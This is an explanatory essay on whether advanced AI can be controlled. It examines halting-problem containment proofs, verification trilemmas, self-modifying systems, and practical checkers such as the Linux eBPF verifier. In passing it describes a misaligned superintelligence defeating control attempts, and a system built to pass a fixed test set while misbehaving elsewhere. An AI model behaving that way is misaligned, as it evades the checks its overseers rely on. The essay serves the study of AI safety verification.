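# Perfect Guarantees and Sufficient Control: What Impossibility Results Show About AI Risk

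## What control can mean and what an impossibility proof denies

In the sense that matters for the debate over AI risk, controlling an AI system means keeping it from causing harm that people have decided not to accept. Since 2016, several authors have proved, or say they have proved, that nobody can do this for a sufficiently advanced AI. Others accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion. The two groups often mean different things by control, and most of the proofs concern one very demanding version of it.

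The AI at issue is usually a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The worry is that it might be misaligned, with goals that conflict with what its developers or humanity want. People can usually stop a misaligned program that is weaker than they are, but a misaligned superintelligence might foresee and defeat their attempts. The outcome could be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably large and permanent loss of humanity's future. Extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake, so the trial and error that made cars and medicines safer may not be available.

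### Strict and lenient demands

"Keep this AI under control" can be a strict demand or a lenient one in at least four respects, and they vary independently.

A regulator might ask a developer to prove that a disaster will not happen, or only to show that it is very unlikely. Aviation uses the weaker standard. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, notes that commercial aircraft are designed for a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. Navaie does not propose the same number for AI, which lacks aviation's accident statistics and well-defined ways of failing. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) warns against reading even "provable safety" as a 100% guarantee, because people can have only probabilistic confidence in mathematical proofs and in software.

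A demand can also cover every situation or only the usual ones. Average-case safety is a low rate of failure on inputs drawn from a given distribution, such as the requests that ordinary users send. Worst-case safety is safety on every possible input or situation, including those that somebody has chosen in order to cause failure. Suppose a model handles 99.9% of requests safely. In most of AI research that would be an excellent score, Navaie observes, but the remaining 0.1% could hide an existential catastrophe. Much depends on who picks the requests. An ordinary user will rarely stumble on a bad one, whereas an attacker who can try ten thousand variations, each with that failure rate, should expect about ten successes. (Worst-case safety need not mean certainty. A combination lock set at random among a million settings gives a burglar one chance in a million on the first guess, whatever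 the guess is. That bound holds in the worst case and is still only a probability.)

Guarantees also differ in how long they must hold. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who holds that people cannot control superintelligence, has the longest period in mind. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his argument, made in an interview, that guaranteeing permanent safety would mean writing the most complex software ever with no bugs and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. A company that plans to retire a model after two years, and wants it to cause no disaster in that time, needs a much weaker guarantee. Safety is harder to guarantee over long periods partly because systems change. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers AI that rewrites its own code and proves that, under fairly general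 conditions, no algorithm can always tell in advance whether a safe version will still be safe after its next rewrite.

Last, the demand may concern any system, or only one that its designers have chosen, perhaps because it is easy to check. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) prove that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. The result depends on the word "arbitrary", so it is consistent with the paper's recommendation to build AI out of components that come with proofs.

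Two combinations of these demands need names. A *perfect guarantee* is an assurance that a system will never cause the specified harm, in any circumstances, for as long as it exists. *Sufficient control* is control that keeps the probability of catastrophe below a stated acceptable level, over a stated period and range of conditions. A developer who claims sufficient control without specifying the probability, period and conditions has not claimed much.

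The impossibility literature mostly concerns perfect guarantees. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), the early version of the best-known paper, Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a flawless set of control strategies that "guarantee that no human comes to harm" and ask whether anyone could then guarantee containment. They specify no acceptable level of risk and no end date.

### Three claims that sound alike

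Readers of an impossibility proof can easily slide between three claims:

- No procedure can judge every system.
- Nobody can show that this system is safe.
- No safe system exists.

The proofs from computer science support the claim that safety is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can correctly determine whether each of infinitely many possible systems is safe. The usual proof shows that such a procedure could also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this.

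It may still be possible to show that a particular system is safe, even if no procedure can do so for every system. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, compares this to mathematics, where Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every statement. Similarly, anyone can see what a program will do if it only prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also argues that undecidability limits the prospects for a general certification procedure but does not make every restricted system hard to verify.

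A weaker conclusion does follow, that any trustworthy method of proof will fail to certify some safe programs. Gumbau Mezquita makes this point about AI systems that are safe but cannot be proved safe in the chosen framework. Showing that a given AI is one of them requires a separate argument about that AI.

The undecidability proofs contradict the claim that no safe system exists, because they rest on Rice's theorem, which applies only to properties that some programs have and others lack. If every program were unsafe, a procedure that always answered "unsafe" would be correct, and the question would be decidable. But the safe program might be one that does nothing, and the theorem would still hold if every program capable enough to count as a superintelligence were dangerous.

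Part of the confusion comes from the word "impossible". *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction by AI, on two uses of the word. It can refer to a mathematical proof from stated axioms, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky says that all his own uses were of the second kind. Someone can have good reasons to think that nobody will build a safe superintelligence soon, but those reasons will also be of the second kind, and they have to depend on evidence about AI and the people who build it.

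### Being safe and being known to be safe

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a short program that separates these two things. It checks in turn whether each even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not. The program is therefore safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists, is true. Computers have found no exception below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, and Pérez-Acle treats the question as open.

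The program is already either safe or unsafe, and proving the conjecture would change only what people know about it. So the absence of a safety proof does not by itself make a system dangerous. Gumbau Mezquita likewise says the theorem does not imply that self-modifying AI systems are in fact unsafe. But a regulator who has to decide this week whether to let a system run can act only on what people know now, so a safe system that nobody can recognise as safe is not much use to them.

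### A lift with 200 states

One example is the rule that a lift must never open its doors between floors. No procedure can determine, for every program that might run a lift, whether the program will ever break this rule. One such program could search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and open the doors between floors if it found one.

One particular lift serves a building with three floors. The car is at a floor or in one of the two gaps between floors, which makes five positions. The doors are open or shut. The controller stores one destination or none (four possibilities), and a door timer counts from 0 to 4 (five values). The lift therefore has 5 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 200 states. At each clock tick, passengers may be pressing any combination of three buttons, which gives eight possible inputs. The current state and the input determine the next state.

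An engineer can check this lift completely. The engineer lists the state in which the lift is switched on, works out the next state for each of the eight inputs, and adds any new states to the list. The engineer then does the same for each added state until no new ones turn up. Because there are only 200 states, the process must end after at most 200 × 8 = 1,600 calculations. In 40 of the 200 states, the car is in a gap with the doors open, which the rule forbids. If none of the 40 is on the list, the lift will never break the rule. If one is, the engineer can trace the button presses that lead to it and repair the controller.

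Passengers could press the buttons in infinitely many sequences, but every sequence only moves the lift among states already on the list, so 1,600 calculations can cover all circumstances and all time. The result is a perfect guarantee for one chosen system, which is consistent with the theorem that no procedure can judge every system.

Engineers call the method model checking. Buzhinsky and Vyatkin (2019), in *Combining closed-loop test generation and execution by means of model checking*, describe it as an exhaustive exploration of how a formal model can behave. They also explain that modeling the machinery along with the controller is often useful because many safety requirements refer to physical equipment, here the position of the car, and not just to the controller's input and output signals.

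We can conclude less about AI from the lift example than we might hope. The guarantee covers only the model, not the lift itself. If a broken sensor reports the wrong floor, and the engineer left broken sensors out of the model, the 1,600 calculations don't apply to what happens next. The lift's rule was also easy to write as a specification, a formal statement of what a system must or must not do. Nobody has an equally precise specification for "do not harm humanity".

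Size is a problem too. Eight bits of memory are enough to number the lift's 200 states, but each further bit doubles the number of possible states, and 300 bits allow about 10<sup>90</sup>, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. As Pérez-Acle puts it, finite does not mean feasible. Buzhinsky and Vyatkin report the same problem with industrial machinery: full checking becomes infeasible for sufficiently complex systems, while testing chosen scenarios remains feasible but is less reliable. Large AI models contain billions of numbers. The obstacles to completely checking any one fixed model on a real computer are therefore its size and the missing specification. Undecidability is a different obstacle, which would remain even for a checker with unlimited time.

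### What the two sides disagree about

One side holds that the proofs rule out a standard nobody needs to meet. Vardi (2011) made the general case in *Solving the Unsolvable*, an editorial about software rather than AI. He wrote that engineering methods "provide confidence" rather than a mathematical guarantee, and that programmers can reason successfully about real programs without solving the halting problem. Jan Leike, then head of AI safety at OpenAI, took a similar view of superintelligence when the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt asked whether safety would have to be essentially perfect. "There is no 'perfect' in the real world", Leike answered, only good enough and not good enough. He said that what counts as good enough depends on how the technology develops.

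The other side holds that the risk of extinction makes the strict standard necessary. Yampolskiy's paper *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that the best anyone can hope for is safer AI, not "100% safe AI", and that safer AI is not enough where existential risk is concerned. The claim that anything short of a perfect guarantee is not enough where extinction is possible can be called the no-partial-safety premise. Hunt's Scientific American article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, which recounts the exchange with Leike, reaches the same conclusion by arguing that a superintelligence would exploit any hole in its safeguards, however small.

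Hunt's argument differs from the bare premise because it derives the strict standard from the lenient one and a prediction about what superintelligence can do. Someone could accept Leike's "good enough" and still demand safeguards without holes, because they believe that a superintelligence finds every hole and that any hole would therefore make catastrophe likely. Evidence could count for or against that prediction, but no experiment will settle the bare premise, which is a judgement about how much risk of extinction anyone may run. Someone who holds the bare premise can still see value in partial safety. Yampolskiy told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%, and that this may be better than nothing.

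Anyone faced with a proof that AI is uncontrollable, an argument for catastrophe, a safety proposal or a law can therefore put the same questions to it:

- Which standard of control does it prove impossible, require or promise: a perfect guarantee, or sufficient control at some stated level?
- Does that standard cover every situation or the typical ones, and for how long?
- Does it concern any system whatever, or one that somebody has chosen or built to be checkable?
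- Is the conclusion that a system is unsafe, or that nobody can know it to be safe?
- Is that the right standard for a harm that nobody could undo?

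## The halting-problem proof that superintelligence cannot be contained

The best-known impossibility proof about AI control is a short extension of Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input.

We can't always find out whether a program will stop by running it, because one that is still going after a year might stop the next day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) gives the example of a program that stops only if it finds a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem. Mathematicians took more than three centuries to prove that no counterexample exists, which means the program never stops.

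### From halting to any other behaviour

Suppose that somebody has written a perfect halt-checker, H. We can use H to build a program that defeats it:

1. Write a program D that takes the text of any program P as its input.
2. D uses H to predict whether P would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If the prediction is "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If the prediction is "runs for ever", D stops at once.
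4. Run D on its own text.

D loops if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will loop. H is wrong in both cases, so a perfect halt-checker cannot exist. This shows only that H fails on at least one program, and H could still be right about most of the programs that people write. *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway* points out that programmers can guarantee halting for whole categories of programs by following certain rules when they write them.

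Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s, extends the result to any yes-or-no question about a program's behaviour, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. (Questions about a program's text, such as how many lines it has, can be easy.) If a checker could always tell whether a program doubles the number it receives, it could also solve the halting problem. For any program A and input i, we can write a new program that first runs A on i, discards the result, and then doubles the number it received. The new program is a doubling program exactly if A stops on i, so the checker would reveal whether A stops. Such a checker therefore cannot exist. The same argument works if the final step is to harm people instead of doubling a number.

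### Running a computation and then doing harm

Alfonseca and five colleagues used that final step in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, whose final version came out in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in January 2021. They describe a superintelligent machine as a program R whose input D is the state of the world. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to humans, "and allows it otherwise". A strategy that always stops the machine from acting therefore doesn't count as containment.

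They do not define harm. They assume that somebody has already done so precisely, and that a checker, Harm, outputs TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE if it would not. They also assume one explicit operation, HarmHumans, that does harm and takes a finite time. The proof then goes as follows:

1. A program called HaltHarm takes a computation T and an input I. It runs T on I, cut off from the outside world so that this part can hurt nobody, and then performs HarmHumans.
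2. If T stops on I, HaltHarm goes on to do harm. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never gets that far.
3. So Harm, applied to HaltHarm with the input (T, I), has to output TRUE exactly when T stops on I.
4. A checker that managed this for every T and I would solve the halting problem. No such checker exists.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend this argument to superintelligent machines by assuming that such a machine could run any program, including HaltHarm. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

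HaltHarm does harm when given a computation that stops immediately, so an inspector looking for systems that are safe on every input can easily reject it. But no procedure can correctly decide, for every input, whether HaltHarm will do harm. The theorem rules out a procedure that always finishes, blocks every harmful run and allows every harmless one, for every program and every input.

The claim presented to the public was stronger than the original. According to the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, the team had shown that controlling a superintelligent AI would be "fundamentally impossible". A 2016 article on the paper's early version, which IMDEA Networks (2016) reposted, made the more modest claim that nobody could make sure an AI "won't ever cause harm to humans". That wording at least describes a perfect guarantee, but the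 theorem leaves open whether somebody could give one for a particular AI.

### Checkers that remain possible

A *sound verifier* never passes an unsafe system, though it may reject safe ones. A *complete verifier* passes every safe system. The proof rules out a verifier that is sound, complete and always finishes, but one that is sound and not complete is easy to write. It could pass only programs whose text contains no instruction that leads, directly or indirectly, to HarmHumans. It would then reject a program that runs HarmHumans only if 1 equals 2, even though that program is safe.

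Iyad Rahwan, one of the co-authors, said in the Max Planck Society's release that if a containment algorithm gave no answer, nobody would know whether it was still analysing the threat or had already stopped the harmful AI. Operators can resolve this with a deadline, keeping the AI switched off until the checker approves it and treating no answer within a week as a refusal. If the checker approves only safe systems, this procedure never runs an unsafe one and always reaches a decision. It fails the paper's definition of containment only because it blocks some harmless runs.

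Another option is to ask only whether a program will do harm within a limited time. *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway* explains that whether a program finishes within ten steps is decidable, because anyone can simulate ten steps and check. Harm within the first ten steps, or the first billion, is decidable for the same reason. This holds even when the question covers every possible input, since a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, reads one symbol per step and so can read at most 100 symbols in 100 steps. That still leaves on the order of 10<sup>30</sup> inputs to try if each symbol is a 0 or a 1. The answer also covers only those 100 steps, so somebody has to switch the machine off by then.

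A developer can also restrict the class of programs, as the engineer did with the 200-state lift. A much larger class contains the programs that fix the number of repetitions of each loop before the loop begins. These programs always stop, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they can compute every function that is feasible to compute "by any conceivable measure of feasible". An AI built this way could still do any calculation that a real computer could finish.

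### What the authors conclude about practice

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people make progress on undecidable problems by accepting approximate solutions. In the best case, they write, we must live with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. That could satisfy someone who wants sufficient control if the rate can be made small, which the theorem does not show. The error rate is also different from the risk, because a sound verifier errs only by rejecting safe systems.

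Alfonseca and colleagues are less hopeful about restricting the class of programs. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works only for highly restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. They argue that a superintelligence would need an unrestricted programming language and the whole state of the world as input to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. This engineering claim needs its own evidence. CSER replied that developers could in principle build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a capable system would pick routines likely to finish and to help. CSER did not conclude that such an AI would be predictable in practice, and called unintended consequences of complex programs a great potential source of risk.

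The step from HaltHarm to superintelligence has a further weakness. The proof needs a machine that carries out whatever a program commands, but a machine could simulate any program without doing that. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. Such a person could work through every step of HaltHarm on paper, including the line "harm humans", without harming anyone.

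To illustrate how hard the practical problem is, the paper uses "busy beavers", the Turing machines of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. The record-holder among five-state machines ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other five-state machines were still unresolved when the paper came out. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof that confirmed the record. The general problem remains undecidable. Any procedure that handles ever larger machines must itself become ever more complex, as Alfonseca and colleagues point out, and a superintelligence would be enormously larger than a five-state machine.

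The paper ends without a verdict on practical safety. People use smartphones every day with no formal guarantee that an app will not start a nuclear war, so requiring a proof would rule out ordinary software too. According to the paper, it is "not obvious" whether superintelligence could be safe in the same practical sense, and computability theory cannot answer the question.

### Building AI that is sure to stop

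If undecidability comes from programs that may never stop, developers could avoid it by building only AI that always stops. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) begins with feed-forward neural networks, which pass data once through a fixed series of layers and so stop after a fixed amount of computation. If the input has L bits, an inspector could run the network on all 2<sup>L</sup> possible inputs and apply a judge function, a program that labels each output acceptable or unacceptable. This makes the network's alignment decidable, though not in any useful amount of time. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, so there are about 10<sup>236</sup> possible images to check.

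Their more practical proposal is a filter. The network runs once, the judge function checks that one output, and if the output fails, the system substitutes a dummy output known to be acceptable. Nobody has to check all the inputs in advance. The filter makes the system slower, and less useful if the dummy output appears often. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the judge function, and Melo and colleagues regard writing one as the main practical difficulty.

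A language model produces text piece by piece and might never produce the marker that ends it, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of steps. But an agent runs the model inside a further loop, which may have no such limit, and a judge function written for single outputs may miss harm that comes from a long series of them. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps, with perhaps 32 final states, few enough for specialists to examine each one. They also suggest rewarding the agent but subtracting a penalty that grows with time until it outweighs any reward. The counter would stop any agent that could not tamper with it, but the penalty would work only if the agent pursues the reward as its designers wrote it, which is hard to assume of an AI that may be misaligned.

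Halting is also not enough for decidability, despite the paper's title. Consider a program that receives a number n, runs some computation T for n steps, and does harm if T has halted by then. This program always halts, and it is safe on every input exactly when T never halts, so a procedure that could judge all such programs would solve the halting problem. The feed-forward case is decidable because the network always halts and its inputs also have a fixed size. The filter avoids the difficulty by judging one output at a time. Melo and colleagues offer decidability as a starting point and say clearly that it does not make a system aligned.

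### One finite machine and all finite machines

In a June 2026 paper, Gumbau Mezquita answers them by arguing that the problem survives even if every AI is finite and always halts. The argument relies mainly on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with stated relations among them, such as the lift's 200 states and the steps from one state to the next. Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure can decide, for every statement in first-order logic (a standard formal language with words like "all", "some" and "not"), whether it is true in all finite structures. Searching the structures in order of size will turn up a counterexample if there is one, but if there is none, the search never ends. Gumbau Mezquita takes the structures to be possible computers and their surroundings, and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all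 possible finite hardware.

An engineer rarely needs to check safety across all finite structures at once. A company that runs an AI in its own data centres has only a few configurations to check, and Gumbau Mezquita states that safety is decidable for any specific one by exhaustive search. The theorem about all finite structures does not prevent this. It matters more to a regulator who wants certificates to carry over automatically to every future computer, but even then it rules out only a method that works for every statement. Some statements can still be proved for every machine at once. For example, lifts of every height might share a design in which the motor cannot run unless the doors are shut and the doors cannot open unless the car is at a floor. If the lift starts at a floor, no step can leave the doors open between floors, and this argument holds for any number of floors, so it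 covers infinitely many finite machines.

Gumbau Mezquita's point about a single machine concerns how much computation it takes to check it. In the worst case, checking is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Computer scientists widely believe that some of these problems take more than polynomial time, though nobody had proved it when the paper appeared. The paper gives the example of chess, which has about 10<sup>44</sup> positions. A computer with unlimited time could find the best move in every position, but no real computer could go through them all. However, worst-case hardness describes only how the required computation grows for the hardest problems of each size. Gumbau Mezquita notes that not every specification is intractable, and checking the lift took at most 1,600 calculations.

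### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita models AI that changes its own code with a computable rule that turns each program into its next version, and considers whether the new version keeps the old one's status as safe or unsafe. If the rule treats programs with the same behaviour alike, then keeping that status is itself a property of behaviour. By Rice's theorem again, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has this property, provided that some programs do and others don't.

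Gumbau Mezquita infers that even if we know today's version is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be. The paper's own example shows that this does not follow. The desired property there is producing an output for every input, and the rewrite deletes every output except the one for input 0. No algorithm can decide in general whether the rewrite will change a program's status, meaning whether it has or lacks the property, because no algorithm can decide whether the program has the property now. But if we already know that it does, we also know that the rewritten version will not.

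The inference does hold for some other rules. For example, a program might only print a description of a computation T and an input I, and a rule might replace it with HaltHarm running that T and I. The original program is harmless, but its replacement is harmless only if T never stops on I, and no procedure can determine that in every case.

The result therefore depends heavily on which rewrites the developer permits. A developer could let an AI adopt a new version only if a small fixed program outside the AI's reach has checked a proof that the version is safe, and otherwise keep the old one. If the first version is safe and the proof-checker works, every later version is safe too, however long the changes continue. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted rewrites can take a system outside the theorem, though this also limits self-improvement. Yet the paper concludes that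 only "narrow" systems, which have stopped changing their behaviour, can have lasting certificates. The proof-checking design is a counterexample unless "general" means free to make any rewrite, which would make the conclusion partly true by definition.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that using another AI as the supervisor leads to an infinite regress, because any supervisor capable of auditing a general AI must itself be a general AI, which would need its own supervisor. The formal version of this argument assumes that every supervisor also rewrites itself. But a proof-checker doesn't have to rewrite itself, and it can be much simpler than the system that wrote the proof, because checking a proof is easier than finding one.

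The paper's remaining results concern checks with limited time or limited observation. If a new version starts work before its check has finished, it runs unchecked. Making it wait prevents this. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that for any finite set of tests fixed in advance, some system behaves well on exactly those tests and badly elsewhere. If the set of tests grows at each stage, the system can change with it and pass every time. Gumbau Mezquita does not suggest that this is likely to happen by accident. The construction applies only to checks that use a system's outputs and not its code. An inspector who reads a program whose only instruction is "output 0" knows what it will do on infinitely many inputs without testing any.

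### Giving up soundness, completeness or speed

Gumbau Mezquita sums up the results on fixed systems as a trilemma: no verification method can be sound, complete and tractable (running in polynomial time), because such a method would solve PSPACE-hard problems in polynomial time. Agarwal (2026) had shown a few months earlier, in *No Certificate for Alignment*, that a sound and tractable check cannot be complete over the full range of inputs. Both results concern methods for a very broad class of problems. For a narrow class, such as lifts with 200 states, listing the reachable states is sound, complete and fast. An engineer working on a powerful AI will probably have to give up at least one of the three properties.

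Giving up completeness means rejecting some safe systems. This preserves the perfect guarantee, at least relative to the specification, but sacrifices usefulness. Several of the containment designs that Gumbau Mezquita reviews make this kind of sacrifice. In one, a monitor blocks every action that it cannot express in a simple formal language. In another, the AI must attach a proof to each action, so it cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too long. If the checker rejects nearly everything, developers will be tempted to do without it. The trilemma does not establish how many safe systems a checker must reject. Pérez-Acle's work on certifying programs bears on that question.

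Giving up tractability means accepting long checking times. Suppose a computer can examine 2<sup>40</sup> states, about a trillion, per second. Checking every state of a system with 60 bits of memory would take 12 days, and a system with 80 bits would take about 35,000 years. Exhaustive checking is reasonable for a lift or a small safety monitor, but for a large AI model it would take so long that the model would effectively never be switched on.

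An engineer who gives up soundness can have a fast check that passes nearly all safe systems, but it will sometimes pass a dangerous one. Gumbau Mezquita describes a scheme close to industry practice, in which developers certify a system at 99.9% confidence, let it change once, and certify it again. If each round had an independent 0.1% chance of passing a dangerous version, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 rounds would be 63%. To keep the overall chance below 1%, the engineer would need to cut the chance per round to about one in 100,000.

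## A 2026 theorem on checking programs, tested on 2.2 million of them

The impossibility proofs show that hard cases exist, but an engineer who has to give up soundness, completeness or speed would also want to know how often they come up. In November 2026 Pérez-Acle, who devised the Goldbach program described earlier, proved another impossibility theorem about checking programs and then used 2.2 million random programs to measure how much the problem matters.

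The theorem concerns an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper, human or automatic, that decides from the code whether each program may run. The gatekeeper can take as long as it likes and can also try the program out in isolation. It might have to enforce any of these rules:

- Safety: the program never performs one specified forbidden action.
- Confidentiality: the program publishes the same report whichever of two secrets it receives.
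- Response: the program eventually answers every request.

Each verdict needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For example, the number 5,000 could be a certificate that a program breaks the safety rule, because anyone can run the program for 5,000 steps and see it take the forbidden action.

### What watching can confirm

Every violation of the safety rule has a certificate of this kind, but some safe programs have no certificate of safety. HaltHarm is a program that runs a computation and does harm if the computation stops. If every safe program had a certificate, we could alternate between running the computation and searching for a certificate that HaltHarm is safe. Eventually we would either see the computation stop or find a certificate showing that it never will. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no checkable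 set of rules can certify every safe program.

Even some violations of confidentiality and response have no certificate. If the first run's report contains a line that the second's lacks, the second run may have stopped, which would be a leak, or it may only be slower. A request that has gone unanswered for a year might still get an answer tomorrow.

More generally, Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm compliance with a rule about visible behaviour only if, for every program that complies, a finite record of its behaviour is enough to establish that it does. Pérez-Acle therefore recommends rules that a program satisfies by visibly doing something, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. Nothing that happens later can undo the program's compliance. But this also means that the rule doesn't limit what the program does next, so it is no substitute for "never do harm".

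### Programs that nobody can certify yet, and others

Pérez-Acle ran the Goldbach program, which looks for an even number that is not the sum of two primes, for up to a million steps. It checked every even number up to 2,000,004 and did nothing forbidden. A similar program checked the false claim that every square is below one million, and the test detected a forbidden action at step 1,001. The test can therefore detect forbidden actions while it runs, but it cannot show what a program would do afterward.

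A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would be a certificate for the program. 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) reported that the AI model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version of the conjecture in September 2026, and that the proof passed a computer check. In the weaker version, every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors. Primes qualify because they have one prime factor, but 8 also qualifies because it has three (2 × 2 × 2). The program looks for sums of two primes, so the new result does not certify it.

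If someone proves the original conjecture, a gatekeeper could approve the program immediately. Other programs are harder to certify. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) describes one whose behaviour cannot be determined from the usual axioms of mathematics.

Even a program that involves no deep mathematics can be uncertifiable. For any trustworthy set of rules, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If the rules certified this program, it would find the certificate and be unsafe. Trustworthy rules don't certify unsafe programs, so the search never succeeds and the program never performs the forbidden action. It is therefore safe, but the rules can't certify it. Such programs can also be short. For four simple checkers of 64 to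 409 characters, the resulting programs were less than 1,000 characters longer than the checkers.

Anyone who knows that the rules are trustworthy can follow this argument and see that the program is safe. A second gatekeeper could therefore certify it, though there would be another safe program it could not certify. So the theorem does not identify any program whose safety nobody can ever know.

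### Adding a time limit

A limit of T steps makes all three rules decidable (for the response rule, over a fixed number of requests), because the gatekeeper can run the program for that long. Could reading the code give the answer sooner?

For the safety rule, Pérez-Acle shows that it cannot do so for every program. Given any checker that always answers "permitted" or "forbidden", we can write a program that does the following:

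1. It runs the checker on its own code, with the limit T.
2. If the checker answers "permitted", the program performs the forbidden action.
3. If the checker answers "forbidden", the program stops without doing anything.

A checker that answers early is wrong in both cases. To be right about this program, the checker must take so long that the program reaches its limit of T steps before acting. If the checker runs c times slower inside another program, it must take at least about T/c steps. With a limit of a billion steps and a tenfold slowdown, that is about 100 million steps. The program stays short because its length grows only with the logarithm of T.

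In the worst case, a check that is always correct is at most a constant factor faster than running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden action if the program attempts it. A check that is much faster on every program must sometimes be wrong or give no answer.

A related result shows that a checker needs about as much memory as the programs it checks if it must give the right answer about every program. This doesn't rule out supervising a large AI with a small program, because a small proof-checker can be sound without meeting that requirement.

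### A list that covers what the gatekeeper must admit

Pérez-Acle's positive theorem starts from the observation that a gatekeeper may not have to admit every safe program. Let O be the set of programs that it must admit, and P the set of all programs that the rule permits. The gatekeeper needs a list A that contains everything in O and nothing outside P:

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

A gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can do this if and only if there is such a list and a procedure that can decide whether any given program is on it. If the gatekeeper is allowed to leave some programs undecided forever, the procedure only needs to eventually confirm each program that is on the list.

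Whether the task is possible depends on which programs the gatekeeper must admit. If O includes every safe program, the task is impossible again. A bank that only needs programs to add up columns of figures could admit only programs that contain no other operations and repeat each loop a fixed number of times. The bank would reject other safe programs, but it doesn't need them.

The theorems don't give a single figure for how many safe programs a sound checker would reject, and Pérez-Acle's counts differ greatly with the rule and the method. One crude list, which admits only systems in which the forbidden action appears nowhere, admitted 71.9% of the safe three-state systems in the study and 47.3% of the safe five-state systems. For a comparable confidentiality list, which admits only systems that publish nothing, the share fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. More careful methods, applied to all 483,641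 programs of one to four instructions, made no errors and certified 98.2% for safety, but only 42.6% of the resolved programs for confidentiality. These programs are tiny, so the percentages are weak evidence of how much a checker would reject in ordinary software.

### Linux, Ethereum and proof-carrying code

Engineers already make these trade-offs. Linux, the operating system on most servers, lets users add small programs called eBPF extensions to its kernel, the core that controls the machine. Before an extension runs, a verifier tries to prove that it accesses memory safely and always finishes. If the verifier can't prove both, it rejects the extension.

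*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program writes two records into an 800-byte block of memory. If the first takes up u bytes, the second starts at byte u and may take up at most 800 − u, so it always ends by byte 800. But the verifier tracks the second record's starting point and length separately, each as a number between 0 and 800. It calculates that the second record could reach byte 1,600, so it rejects the program.

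Developers run into this regularly. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that developers of popular projects had made to get past the verifier, and found that the original program was safe in every case. The most common remedy, used in 27 cases, was to break up a large program that exceeded the verifier's limits. The 72 were chosen because the verifier had caused trouble, so they do not show what share of safe programs it rejects. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*, the verifier will explore at most a million instructions, and the only way to find out whether it will accept a program is to try. A sound verifier has to reject some safe programs, but in practice this one is not fully sound, and *BeePL* (2025) notes that it has also accepted unsafe programs.

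Proof-carrying code is one way to reject fewer safe programs. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it is safe, and the kernel only has to check the proof. Cai and colleagues report that two research systems of this kind have accepted thousands of safe extensions that the verifier used to reject. The proof for the 800-byte example has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long.

The guarantee depends on the proof-checker being correct. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in one such checker, about 5,000 lines of code, while describing it mathematically. It left some proof steps unchecked, and some of its algebra was wrong. They showed that an attacker could forge certificates and get unsafe programs accepted. Their replacement, Keel, is faster and comes with a computer-checked proof that it accepts only valid certificates. That proof still assumes that the C compiler works and that the existing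 verifier has correctly stated what needs proving.

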